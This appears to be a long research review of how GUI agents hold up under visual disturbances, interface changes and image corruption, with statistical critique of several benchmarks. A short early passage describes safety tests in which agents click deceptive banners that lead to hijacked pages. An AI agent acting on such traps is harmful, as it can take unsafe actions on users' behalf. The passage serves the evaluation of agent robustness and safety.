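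Wu and colleagues call the pattern exploratory because the frameworks differ in many other ways, including platform, planning method and the way they carry out actions. Claude Computer Use also runs a different model. The two phone agents are more comparable, since both ran GPT-5.5 on the same apps, but Mobile-Agent-E has separate stages for planning and for reflecting on its actions, which could help it recover. The samples are also small. If two equally robust agents each had eight successes to lose, a gap at least as large as one loss against five would occur about 12% of the time by Fisher's exact test.

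### Safety under disturbance

Disturbances also lowered the share of safe runs for every framework. A run counted as unsafe if the agent took an action from a list written for that task or reached a harmful result, such as a page announcing that it had been hijacked. Among the web agents, Claude Computer Use had the largest drop, from 98.6% to 78.6%. Among the phone agents, Mobile-Agent-E fell from 100% to 80.0% and AppAgent from 100% to 54.3%.

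Part of this decline is built into the test, because some unsafe actions are clicks on traps that exist only in the disturbed version. In one shopping task, the agent should have typed "white dress" into the search box but clicked a deceptive banner, which took it to a hijacked page. It searched that page's source code for the dress, gave up and returned to the shop, but ran out of steps before it could report an answer.

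Claude Computer Use lost few successes under visual disturbances but had the largest safety decline on the web, so an agent that completes tasks despite visual disturbances may still fall for traps. Because no other framework ran on Opus 4.8, the experiment can't show whether the model or the framework was responsible. Wu and colleagues also don't report safety for each category of disturbance, so the results don't show whether a dark or blurred screen makes an agent more likely to click something harmful.

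### Three attempts and ten steps

Counting a task as solved after one success in three attempts makes agents look more reliable than they are. If a disturbance lowers an agent's chance of success on each attempt from 80% to 50%, the agent fails two and a half times as often, but its chance of at least one success in three attempts falls only from 99.2% to 87.5%, a relative drop of 12%. The chance that all three attempts succeed falls from 51.2% to 12.5%.

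The gap between these measures can be large, as Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found in their repeated OSWorld runs. The 16.0% drop under visual changes in RealGUINoise may therefore understate how often a changed screen would cause problems for someone who runs an agent once.

The ten-step limit has the opposite effect, because it can turn a slow recovery into a failure. In a pilot study, people completed all the selected tasks within ten steps, but agents tend to need more steps than people. In StressWeb, which allowed 100 steps, people averaged 7.0 on the undisturbed sites, while the models' averages ranged from 49 to 80. These figures aren't directly comparable with RealGUINoise, because the tasks differ and one RealGUINoise step can contain several actions, but they suggest that a limit that is long enough for people may be tight for agents.

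### The number of tasks behind each result

Most disturbances were tested on about five tasks each. The phone portion has seven disturbances and 35 tasks, seven in each of five apps, which suggests that each disturbance appears once in every app. For the web, Wu and colleagues list 39 disturbances and 172 tasks, or an average of 4.4 tasks per disturbance. The web and phone disturbances add up to 46, but the paper gives a total of 42 and doesn't explain the difference. If 42 is correct and the web has only 35 disturbances, the web average is 4.9 tasks.

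AppAgent's score fell by 78.6%, from 14 of 35 tasks (40.0%) to 3 (8.6%). The loss is large and unlikely to be due to chance, but the sample is too small to divide among seven disturbances. A 100% drop for a single phone disturbance might mean that an agent lost only one or two successes.

Some web results may rest on fewer tasks than the paper implies. Self-Operating Computer's 85.6% and WebVoyager's 31.3% don't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 172. WebVoyager's fall from 31.3% to 17.9% would fit, for example, 21 and then 12 successes out of 67 tasks, in which case it would have encountered each disturbance only about twice. Wu and colleagues say they ran only "compatible" pairs of agents and tasks, which might explain the smaller number, but they don't say how many tasks each agent attempted.

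### Grading by a language model

Wu and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to judge whether each run succeeded, whether it was safe and how far its actions had changed. Its judgements matched those of human reviewers in 94.4% of cases for success and 97.2% for safety. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.88 for success and 0.84 for safety.

These figures are encouraging, but they are consistent with a sample as small as 36 runs, with only three or four unsafe ones. For the action difference rate, the researchers checked only that the grader could count steps that the researchers had deliberately removed, added or replaced. The grader was also given the name of the disturbance, so the grading wasn't blind.

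Some tasks are harder to grade than others. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark of phone tasks, a language model made no errors judging whether an agent had performed a given tap or swipe, but it was wrong 13% to 16% of the time on criteria such as whether the agent had summarised something correctly. RealGUINoise includes both navigation and summaries. Human reviewers in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) gave the same verdict on success only 88.4% of the time before they discussed their differences.

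Random grading errors that are equally common in both versions of a task are unlikely to explain the overall decline, because they wouldn't create a drop on their own. They matter more for individual disturbances, where one grading error could noticeably change the result.

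## Whether robustness to image corruption predicts robustness to interface changes

The evidence suggests that robustness to image corruption predicts robustness to interface changes only weakly, and mainly where the interface change also removes detail from the image. Image corruption, such as blur, damages the picture but leaves its contents in place. In RealGUINoise, Wu and colleagues found almost no loss from a grayscale blur, whereas Wang and colleagues found that 70% browser zoom significantly lowered hit rates in 9 of 12 comparisons. Researchers were testing vision models on corrupted photographs long before they tested agents on altered software, and such tests are easy to run. If they reliably predicted how a model copes with a new layout or theme, developers could avoid much of the work of modifying real programs.

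### Fifteen kinds of damage in ImageNet-C

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and the usual task is to name the object in each one. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a version of the test photographs damaged in 15 ways.

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
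| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Zoom blur imitates a camera moving quickly towards an object and is unrelated to browser zoom. Each of the 15 corruptions has five levels of severity, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the test set. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, so that a good score would reflect general robustness.

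Some corruptions are harder than others, so the scoring compares each model with AlexNet, an early image classifier. If E(s, c) is the share of images a model mislabels under corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [the same sum for AlexNet]

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of a network's corruption errors over the 15 corruptions, and lower is better. Suppose AlexNet mislabels 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of images at the five levels of fog, and a newer network mislabels 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%. The sums are 350 and 250, so the newer network's corruption error for fog is 250/350, or 71%.

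That looks like a gain in robustness, but the newer network may just be better at naming objects in any photograph. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also define a relative version, which subtracts each model's error on clean images. Clean error is 43.5% for AlexNet and 23.9% for ResNet-50, a later network. Using those values in the fog example, AlexNet's errors rise by a total of 350 − 5 × 43.5 = 132.5 and the newer network's by 250 − 5 × 23.9 = 130.5. The ratio of the two increases, the relative corruption error, is 98%, so fog harms the networks almost equally. In the real results, ResNet-50 similarly had an mCE of 76.7%, but relative robustness had barely changed since AlexNet.

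The same paper introduced ImageNet-P, which is closer to an interface change. It includes short sequences in which a photograph slides sideways one pixel at a time, rotates or changes scale, and it measures how often the model's answer changes from frame to frame. Hendrycks and Dietterich observed that robustness to corruption and stability under these small changes were distinct properties. An earlier draft, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), instead included Icons-50, a dataset for testing classifiers on new styles of known objects. Icons-50 is a forerunner of the restyled pages in GUI-Perturbed, but ImageNet-C became the standard test.

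### From synthetic damage to natural changes

ImageNet-C uses software to corrupt images, so it was unclear whether scores on it predicted robustness to changes that arise naturally. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. One of the natural changes was ImageNetV2, a reproduction of the original test set with new photographs.

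More accurate models also did better on the new photographs, so Taori and colleagues measured what they call effective robustness:

effective robustness = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Here acc₁ is a model's accuracy on the original test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the changed one, and β(acc₁) is the changed-test accuracy expected from the trend among ordinary models. If ordinary models that get 76% on the original test get 64% on the new photographs, a model that gets 76% and 66% has an effective robustness of 2 points.

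Among models with special robustness training or extra data, effective robustness to image corruption correlated at only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so the first accounts for about 6% of the variation in the second. Robustness to some individual corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, tracked robustness to natural changes better than the average over all corruptions did, but training on those corruptions brought little benefit. Only training on larger and more varied datasets helped across several natural changes, but the gains were small and inconsistent.

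Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, disputed the conclusion that results on synthetic tests are a poor guide to performance on real images. They collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs and found that every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these. They also tested 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Training on images heavily distorted by AugMix and DeepAugment cut ResNet-50's error on the renditions from 63.9% to 53.2%, while its error on ordinary photographs of the same objects stayed at about 8%.

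But the benefit did not extend to every kind of change. On photographs of shopfronts, ResNet-50's error rose from 27.2% in North America to 56.7% in France, and the best training method reduced the French figure only to 55.4%. In a clothing recognition test, the standard model's score fell from 77.6 to 39.4 out of 100 when the items appeared smaller than in training. The eight alternatives, including those trained on distorted images, scored between 37.6 and 40.0.

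The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Robustness to synthetic image corruption carried over to changes in texture and sharpness, but hardly at all to changes in size, viewpoint or location. Browser zoom and rearranged windows are more like the second group of changes.

### Corruption tests of vision-language models

Those results concern classifiers that choose one label for a photograph. GUI agents run on vision-language models, which learn from far more varied images. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025), a study of basic visual abilities, reports that such models are fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because their training data already contains them. Researchers still use the ImageNet-C approach. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) mainly tests distracting content, but also applies 20 corruptions,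 most at five severities.

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026), the broadest recent test, applies 49 kinds of alteration to the images in two sets of multiple-choice questions. The table shows the average drop in accuracy for nine open models on MMBench, the set that depends more on the images.

| Alteration | Fall in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Much lower brightness | 1.6 |
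| Grayscale | 3.2 |
| Left-right mirror image | 6.9 |
| Frosted-glass blur, lowest severity | 8.1 |
| Inverted colours | 10.1 |
| Upside-down image | 10.3 |

The largest drop was 33.9 points. Upsampling and elastic stretching, which distort the edges and shapes of objects, did the most harm. Noise, compression and changes of brightness usually did less, even when the images looked badly damaged to a person. Saxena and colleagues describe the models as "semantically strong but spatially fragile". They suggest this happens because the models divide an image into small patches, and stretching or resampling disturbs the pattern within each patch.

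This fits the finding that zoom harms agents more than blur does, but the comparison has limits. Redesigning a program leaves its text legible and doesn't change which button is correct. Mirroring an image, however, makes its text hard to read and can change the right answer to a question about left and right, and inverting colours can change the right answer to a question about colour.

The study also shows how poorly a robustness ranking can carry over, even when the corruptions stay the same. A standard measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's correlation,

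ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It equals 1 if the orders match, −1 if one reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Ranking the nine models by their published mCE on MMBench and on MMMU-Pro, the other set of questions, gives a correlation of only 0.18. InternVL3.5-14B comes seventh on one and first on the other.

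Part of the reason is that MMMU-Pro depends less on vision. Removing the images lowers accuracy by an average of 11.9 points on MMMU-Pro, compared with 46.7 on MMBench, so an mCE on MMMU-Pro largely reflects a model's knowledge. But clicking on a small icon differs from answering questions about photographs at least as much as MMMU-Pro differs from MMBench.

### Blur and low resolution on screenshots

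In *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks*, Zhao, Chen and Wang (2025) applied corruption tests to screenshots and measured hit rates on ScreenSpot-v2. They left out lighting and perspective changes because screenshots don't pass through a camera. By the same reasoning, only about four of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C are likely on a real screen: brightness, contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression.

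Zhao and colleagues used Gaussian noise, Gaussian blur, colour jitter and changed contrast to represent differences between operating systems, themes and display software. This assumes that corrupting an image can stand in for changing the interface. The largest drop was 5.27%, for OS-Atlas-Base-7B under Gaussian blur. Zhao and colleagues do not specify whether this figure is absolute or relative, but the drop is small either way.

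Low resolution did far more harm. The paper gives the reduced size as "256x784 pixels", which probably means 256 patches of 784 pixels each, or about 200,000 pixels. At that size, a 1920 by 1080 screenshot would shrink to about 597 by 336, and a 24-pixel icon to between 7 and 8 pixels. The default setting in AgentHijack keeps about 2.6 times as many pixels.

| Target | OS-Atlas, high resolution | OS-Atlas, low resolution | UGround, high resolution | UGround, low resolution |
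|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone text | 94.1% | 72.4% | 96.2% | 94.5% |
| Phone icons | 73.0% | 41.2% | 83.9% | 70.1% |
| Desktop text | 92.8% | 48.5% | 94.9% | 85.1% |
| Desktop icons | 66.4% | 26.4% | 75.7% | 55.0% |
| Web text | 89.3% | 43.2% | 91.9% | 65.8% |
| Web icons | 78.3% | 37.4% | 78.3% | 50.7% |
| Average | 82.3% | 44.9% | 86.8% | 70.2% |

OS-Atlas lost 37.5 percentage points, or 46% of its original hit rate, while UGround-V1-7B lost 16.6 points, or 19%. Both models build on Qwen2-VL, so their later training must account for much of the difference. UGround lost less than 2 points on phone text, probably because text on phones is large relative to the screen.

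At low resolution, OS-Atlas did worse than SeeClick, an older model that always runs at about that resolution and scored 52.1%. A model trained on high-resolution screenshots may therefore do poorly on low-resolution ones, even when they contain enough information to find many of the targets.

The study also covers deliberate attacks, in which someone alters pixels to mislead a model, but a model's performance under these attacks is weak evidence of how it handles ordinary changes of theme or layout.

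### Noise, masks and crops in OS-SPEAR

*OS-SPEAR* (Wu, Hua and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from RealGUINoise, compared noise with two other visual changes on a much larger group of agents. It tested 22 open models on each version of 1,000 screenshots from AndroidControl, a collection of recorded phone tasks. The agents had to choose the correct next action for a single step, which requires some planning as well as grounding.

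The researchers added Gaussian noise at three strengths, labelled 30%, 50% and 70%. For masking, they blacked out random components other than the target. The third change, which they call "zoom-in", crops the screen while keeping the target. The table averages the published results for all 22 agents.

| Change to the screenshot | Mean success per step | Fall, percentage points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
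| None | 58.7% | | |
| 30% noise | 57.2% | 1.5 | 2.6% |
| 50% noise | 56.4% | 2.3 | 3.9% |
| 70% noise | 55.6% | 3.2 | 5.4% |
| Cropping ("zoom-in") | 54.6% | 4.2 | 7.1% |
| Masking | 52.0% | 6.7 | 11.4% |

OS-SPEAR (Wu et al.) concludes that agents depend heavily on seeing the complete screen, and that noise has a much smaller impact because it preserves the screen's structure. The masking results support this, since masks lowered the scores of 19 of the 22 agents more than the strongest noise did. The cropping results are weaker evidence. On average, cropping lowered scores by only one point more than 70% noise did, and 8 agents lost more from the noise. The comparison also depends on how much of the screen the researchers removed and how much noise they added.

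The OS-SPEAR cropping result is evidence about missing context, and it neither confirms nor contradicts the losses under browser zoom. Zooming a page out to 70% shrinks the target, whereas cropping removes content and leaves the target at least as large relative to the picture. Zooming in is more like cropping because it pushes some content out of view, but the browser also rearranges the page, and the agent can scroll to the missing content.

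Missing context could hurt planning even when the target is clearly visible. If a mask covers the heading of a settings page or the text already typed into a form, the agent may not know which step comes next. Adding misleading context to the prompt, in the form of a list of steps from an unrelated task, lowered average success by 11.0 points, more than any of the visual changes did.

### Where corruption and interface changes overlap

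Image corruption removes detail but leaves every control where it was. A model that fails on a corrupted screenshot usually fails because it can't make out the target. Most interface changes preserve detail but move, resize or recolour the target, while some also remove detail. A model can therefore fail on a sharp image because the target's position or appearance is unfamiliar.

| Interface change | Effect on the target | Closest corruption |
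|---|---|---|
| Software shrinks the screenshot | Loses detail, same relative position | Downsampling, pixelation |
| Browser zoom at 70% | Loses some detail, moves | Downsampling, in part |
| Smaller text | Loses some detail, moves little | Downsampling, in part |
| Low-contrast theme | Becomes fainter, same position | Reduced contrast |
| Dark theme | Changes colour, same position | Inverted colours, loosely |
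| Moved buttons or icons | Keeps its detail, moves | None in ImageNet-C |
| Overlapping windows | Partly or wholly hidden | Masking, in part |

The case for prediction is strongest in the first four rows. A model that reads small, faint or blurred controls well should also cope better when an interface makes them small or faint. Results from *UI-Zoomer*, a method that crops and enlarges part of the screen before the model clicks, suggest that difficulty seeing detail limits performance. The gains were largest on the high-resolution screens of ScreenSpot-Pro, where they were slightly larger for icons (12.5%) than for text (11.1%).

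How a model handles image resolution could also affect both kinds of robustness. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) suggests that models such as Qwen2.5-VL, which process images at varying resolutions, may partly compensate for blur, while models that resize every image to a fixed size may lose fine detail more easily. Resizing to a fixed size would also hurt a model on a 4K screen. The paper presents its explanation as a hypothesis, because the models it compares also differ in other ways.

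There is little reason to expect robustness to image corruption to predict robustness to moved controls. Adding noise to a screenshot doesn't reveal whether a model relies on the search box being at the top of the page, because the box stays there. A model that does rely on this might even look unusually robust to noise, since it could click in the usual place without seeing the box clearly. The blind replay scripts are the extreme case, since blur can't affect them at all.

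Theme changes are only partly like image corruption. Colour jitter changes the whole screenshot at once, whereas a theme recolours backgrounds, text and buttons separately and normally leaves photographs alone. Inverting an image therefore resembles a dark theme only loosely. In the OpenApps study, UI-TARS-1.5-7B performed well with the dark theme at two resolutions but failed at a third, which a single colour test would have missed.

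The word "corruption" now covers more than image damage, which makes results harder to compare. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as a classifier's average accuracy over a set of damaged images. *AgentHijack* adapts this definition to agents by averaging task success over its disturbances, so a lost network connection counts as a corruption. An agent could score well on such a benchmark mostly by handling pop-ups and lock screens, so a good average would be weak evidence of robustness to blur or layout changes.

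### Comparing the rankings

A corruption test would be a useful predictor if the models whose scores drop least under corruption also had the smallest drops under interface changes. The comparison should use drops in score rather than raw scores, for the reason Taori and colleagues give: a strong model tends to score well under any condition, so the raw rankings would agree even if the two kinds of robustness were unrelated.

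No published study appears to have ranked the same models by both kinds of robustness. The closest data are the OS-SPEAR results, with cropping and masking in place of interface changes. The Spearman correlations below were calculated from the published scores of its 22 agents.

| Comparison | Spearman's correlation |
|---|---|
| Score under 70% noise and score after cropping | 0.84 |
| Score on intact screenshots and score after cropping | 0.87 |
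| Loss under 70% noise and loss after cropping | 0.30 |
| Loss under 70% noise and loss after masking | 0.32 |
| Loss after masking and loss after cropping | 0.63 |

An agent's score on intact screenshots predicts its score after cropping slightly better than its score under noise does, so the 0.84 correlation doesn't show that robustness to noise predicts robustness to cropping. When the correlation is calculated from drops in score instead, it falls to 0.30. With 22 agents, it would have to exceed about 0.43 to be significant at the 5% level, and the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.6. The drops from masking and cropping are much more strongly correlated, as we would expect if both mainly test how an agent copes with missing context.

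A noise test could be a misleading guide to how well an individual agent handles cropping. AgentCPM-GUI-8B lost nothing under 70% noise but lost 11.1 points after cropping, the most of any agent. Qwen2.5-VL-72B lost the most under noise, 8.0 points, but only 2.0 points after cropping.

All of an agent's losses are measured from its one score on intact screenshots, so an agent that scored high on those by luck would appear to lose more from every change, which raises these correlations. Chance variation in the scores on altered screenshots lowers them, because it makes the ranking of agents by their loss under noise less reliable. Most of the agents' losses under 70% noise lie within two points of one another, and the standard error of an agent's loss is about one point if a tenth of its outcomes change between two versions of 1,000 screenshots.

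A few models appear in both OS-SPEAR and a study of real interface changes. The table compares their relative losses under OS-SPEAR's 70% noise with those in the shrunken-window test by Jandial and colleagues and on the landscape tablet in VenusBench-Mobile.

| Model | Loss under 70% noise | Loss in shrunken window | Loss on landscape tablet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 4.7% | 37% | |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 5.7% | 23% | |
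| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.9% | 54% | |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 4.8% | | 100% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 5.9% | | 40% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6.8% | | 0% |

The rankings agree only on which model did worst with the shrunken window, and they are exactly reversed for the tablet. Neither result means much, because three models will land in exactly reversed order one time in six by chance, and the tablet test had only 20 tasks, so GUI-Owl's 100% loss amounts to three tasks.

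In the one comparison available, corruption tests on photographs also failed to predict which model would be more robust to interface changes. On MMBench, Saxena and colleagues found Qwen3-VL-8B more robust than Gemma 3 12B, with an mCE of 70.8% against 100%. But with Set-of-Marks in TimeWarp, Qwen's success rate was 88% lower on its worst website design than on its best, compared with 50% for Gemma. Content outside the screenshot may explain part of Qwen's drop, and two models are too few to establish a trend.

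A proper test would need about 30 models to detect a correlation of 0.5 reliably. Each model would face noise, blur and downsampling on one half of a set of screenshots, and browser zoom, new themes and moved controls on the other half, so that a baseline score that was high by chance wouldn't inflate both losses. The researchers should report the correlation for each pair of image corruption and interface change separately, because losses under downsampling might predict losses under browser zoom quite well but not predict losses from moved buttons at all.

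## Missed clicks and wrong plans in the ComponentBench study

When a changed screen makes an agent fail, the agent may have missed the right control or chosen the wrong step. Developers need to know which, because better vision won't help an agent that doesn't know it has to press "Apply". In *ComponentBench*, Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran the same models on the same short web tasks with and without the accessibility tree, a text list of the controls. On moderately cluttered pages, success was 14.3 percentage points lower for pixel-only agents but only 0.2 points lower for agents that also had the tree. This suggests that clutter mainly makes controls harder to find, although the cluttered tasks may have differed in other ways.

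### Five ways to tell the failures apart

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Test single clicks on still screenshots | Whether a model finds the control an instruction refers to | Some instructions still require planning, and the model can't recover from a miss |
| Give the same model another view of the page | How much it loses when it must find controls in the image | The other view may add information or change the available actions |
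| Replace the part that locates controls but keep the planner | How much better grounding raises task success | The planner may already have named the wrong control |
| Supply the correct location | How much of a loss remains once grounding is no longer a problem | The location may give away the right step |
| Label failed runs | Which errors occur, and how often | The labels depend on the rules and on what the agent wrote about its intentions |

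Single-click tests come closest to isolating grounding, and Wang and colleagues used one to measure the losses under browser zoom. But even a single click can require some planning, since an instruction such as "make the line thicker" doesn't name the control. *Phi-Ground Tech Report* (2025) classifies 30.7% of one grounding model's errors on ScreenSpot-Pro as "planning omissions" and 24.8% as planning errors. The planning errors tended to occur where several regions looked alike or the task required knowledge of the program.

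An agent's grounding model, which locates elements on the screen, is easiest to replace when a separate model does the planning. In the iPhone agent from *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation* (2026), the planner writes the next step in words, and a grounding model turns it into an action at specific coordinates. *MMBench-GUI* (2025) varied planning and grounding in turn and found that task success rose roughly in line with grounding accuracy, while better planning brought diminishing gains. *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* reports that better grounding raised the success of general-purpose models on OSWorld from 23% to 51%.

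Those results show that poor grounding held agents back on ordinary screens, but not that it explains the losses on altered ones. The closest evidence on that comes from UI-CUBE, where a stronger planner reduced the losses on 4K displays even though the locating component stayed the same.

Loose labeling rules can also blur the distinction between missed clicks and wrong plans. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) counts a failure as a grounding error only if the agent's written reasoning identified the correct target but its action missed. This rule keeps wrong choices out of the grounding category, but it assumes that the reasoning reflects what the agent was trying to do.

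### Short tasks on 97 kinds of control

ComponentBench has 2,910 tasks, 30 for each of 97 kinds of web control, such as date pickers, sliders and sortable lists. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro wrote the specifications, and Anthropic's Claude Code built nearly all the pages from three widely used libraries of web controls. A person then completed every task twice to check that it worked. The tasks took this person an average of 2.7 steps each, so they involve little long-range planning that could go wrong.

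In one task, a page shows three similar tables labelled "Orders", "Invoices" and "Payouts". The agent must filter the invoices by payment status and currency, then press that table's "Apply" button. A program checks the final state of the page, so the agent fails if it filters the wrong table or does not apply the change.

Each specification records eight features of the page: theme, spacing, layout, placement, scale, clutter, the number of similar controls, and whether the guidance is textual or visual. The dataset files for ComponentBench define clutter as the number of interactive elements in view other than the control under test.

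The researchers gave the models three main views of each page: pixels only, Set-of-Marks, and the accessibility tree with a plain screenshot. The pages, success checks and 20-step limit were the same in all three.

| Model | Accessibility tree and screenshot | Set-of-Marks | Pixels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6% | 87.1% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.1% | 78.5% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5% | 77.0% | 83.8% |
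| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1% | 74.7% | 77.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.7% | 73.5% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.0% | 54.4% | 50.5% |

GPT-5 mini scored 34.2 points lower from pixels than with the tree, but Set-of-Marks recovered 29.6 of those points. With Set-of-Marks, the model still has to recognise the right control in the image but doesn't have to give its coordinates. GPT-5 mini therefore seems to recognise most controls and to have trouble mainly with giving their coordinates. Set-of-Marks recovered only 3.9 of the 26.5 points that Qwen3-VL-235B lost without the tree. That model probably has more trouble reading the page, which the tree makes easier by listing the names of controls.

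Set-of-Marks can also lower scores. GPT-5.4 did 6.8 points worse with it than from pixels alone. On drag-and-drop tasks, six models averaged 57.4% from pixels but 31.8% with Set-of-Marks. A change of view can hide part of the page or make some actions harder, so the difference between two views measures more than grounding.

A seventh model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, worked from pixels in its own software. It solved 12.6% of the tasks and reached the step limit in 87%. Its success rate has little room to fall on difficult pages, so the results from the other six models are more useful for studying clutter and spacing.

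The researchers also repeated some runs without changing anything, a check that Wang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues did not report. Across 278 tasks, overall success rates differed by at most 1.4 points between two runs, but results on individual tasks varied more. GPT-5 mini solved 52.5% of the tasks from pixels both times, yet 17.3% of the outcomes changed. A difference of 14 points between large groups of tasks is therefore unlikely to be noise, but a changed outcome on one task is weak evidence of a real difference.

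### The cost of clutter and compact spacing

The table shows how much lower success was on pages with each feature, averaged across models.

| Page feature | Fall, pixels only | Fall, accessibility tree | Gap between the two views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium clutter | 14.3 points | 0.2 points | Widened from 10 to 24 points |
| Compact spacing | 13.6 points | 4.5 points | Widened from 12 to 21 points |

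Guan and colleagues report these drops with a percent sign, but they must be percentage points, because the differences between them match how much the gap between the two views widened. The gap grew by about 14 points under medium clutter (14.3 minus 0.2) and about 9 under compact spacing (13.6 minus 4.5). The pixel-only agents solved roughly 70% of the tasks on plain pages, so each of their drops is about 20% in relative terms.

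The main difficulty with clutter seems to be finding the right control in the image and pointing at it. If clutter mainly disrupted planning, the agents with the tree should have done worse too, because they had the same instructions, needed to reach the same final state, and had the extra elements in their tree. But their success barely changed. Browser-Use, an agent framework that acts on elements in the page's code, lost only 0.8 points.

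The case is weaker for compact spacing because the agents with the tree also did worse, so the compact tasks may have been harder for reasons unrelated to vision. Subtracting the tree agents' drop leaves 9.1 points, a better estimate of the extra drop caused by working from pixels.

In RealGUINoise, by contrast, agents that selected elements from a list generally lost more performance under visual disturbances than agents that clicked coordinates. But that study compared different frameworks, and some of its disturbances added content that could make the list differ from the screen. ComponentBench gives one model several views within the same software, and its clutter is ordinary page content, which the tree should describe correctly.

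### GPT-5.4 on plain and cluttered pages

GPT-5.4 is a useful example because it normally does better without the tree. On cluttered pages, the order reverses.

| Clutter | Number of tasks | Pixels only | Accessibility tree | Pixel-only lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,751 | 86.1% | 81.6% | 4.5 points |
| Medium | 339 | 72.6% | 82.3% | −9.7 points |

Working from pixels, GPT-5.4 failed 13.9% of the tasks on plain pages and 27.4% on cluttered ones, about twice as many. With the tree, it did slightly better on the cluttered pages. The extra loss from working without the tree is

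(86.1 − 72.6) − (81.6 − 82.3) = 13.5 + 0.7 = 14.2 percentage points

On the cluttered pages, the percentages correspond to 279 of 339 tasks solved with the tree and 246 of the same 339 solved from pixels. This difference is significant under McNemar's test no matter how much the two versions' failures overlap, so the tree's lead on these pages is unlikely to be due to chance.

The comparison between plain and cluttered pages is less reliable because they contain different tasks. Guan and colleagues told GPT-5.2 Pro to use plain pages for easy tasks and to create hard ones with clutter, compact spacing, several similar controls or nested menus, so cluttered pages may also have smaller targets or more lookalikes. The gap between tree and pixel scores generally widens with difficulty. Agents averaged 87.7% with the tree and 83.0% from pixels in the easiest of four difficulty tiers, and 71.4%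 and 49.5% in the hardest.

General difficulty can't easily explain the clutter result, though. Success with the tree fell by 16 points from the easiest tier to the hardest but hardly changed under medium clutter. The cause could still be something that often accompanies clutter and hurts only pixel-only agents, such as small targets, rather than clutter itself. The extra failures would still be mostly grounding failures in that case.

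Researchers could settle this with a paired test that shows each task once with the surrounding content and once without it, keeping the interface control the same size and in the same place. The pages are ordinary web code, so this would take much less work than building a new benchmark.

### No separate results for theme and scale

The paper reports how many tasks have each theme and scale, but not the success rates for each. Of the 2,910 tasks, 310 use a dark theme and 272 have small controls. Only four have large controls, too few for a comparison. The definitions in the ComponentBench dataset also list a high-contrast theme, but every task is either light or dark.

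The researchers have published their runs, so others could calculate the missing rates. With 310 dark tasks, a comparison of one model's dark and light results could reliably detect only a difference of at least about seven or eight points. It would have the same weakness as the clutter comparison, since the dark and light tasks aren't the same.

When it wrote the tasks, GPT-5.2 Pro rated how hard each target should be to reach. This rating had a correlation with failure of 0.36 for the pixel-only agents and 0.17 for those with the tree, which is the closest published result to one for scale. It fits the view that small or awkwardly placed controls mainly hurt agents working from pixels. But the rating is the model's prediction and doesn't measure size directly.

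### What went wrong in the failed runs

Guan and colleagues labelled failed runs in two ways. They used a program to apply fixed rules to 8,864 runs by five models, and GPT-5.4 to label 2,752 runs by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from the logs and screenshots.

| Main failure | Fixed rules, five models | GPT-5.4's labels, one model |
|---|---|---|
| Couldn't set a slider or meter to the required value | 20.2% | No such category |
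| Lost an open menu, editor or selection before finishing | 19.9% | 15.0% |
| Didn't confirm or save the change | 11.6% | 20.0% |
| Missed the target or used the wrong one of several similar controls | 11.2% | 31.6% |
| Repeated actions without progress | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Didn't know the procedure for the control | 9.6% | 24.1% |
| Failed to carry out a drag | 4.3% | No such category |
| Entered or selected the wrong value | 3.6% | 3.3% |
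| Other or unclear | 8.4% | 0.3% |

Many of these failures are neither missed clicks nor wrong plans in the usual sense. An agent that sets both filters correctly but doesn't press "Apply" has understood the goal and found the controls it looked for. A broad definition of planning would include this error because the agent left out a step. But the agent mainly lacked knowledge of how that control saves a change, which better visual perception or a better overall plan wouldn't supply.

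Sliders and meters cause a different problem. In one run, GPT-5.4 mini had to drag a server's load meter to 42%. It chose the correct meter immediately, but the meter's full range was only about 100 pixels wide, so each pixel changed the value by about one percentage point. The agent kept overshooting and making smaller corrections until it ran out of steps with the meter at about 28%.

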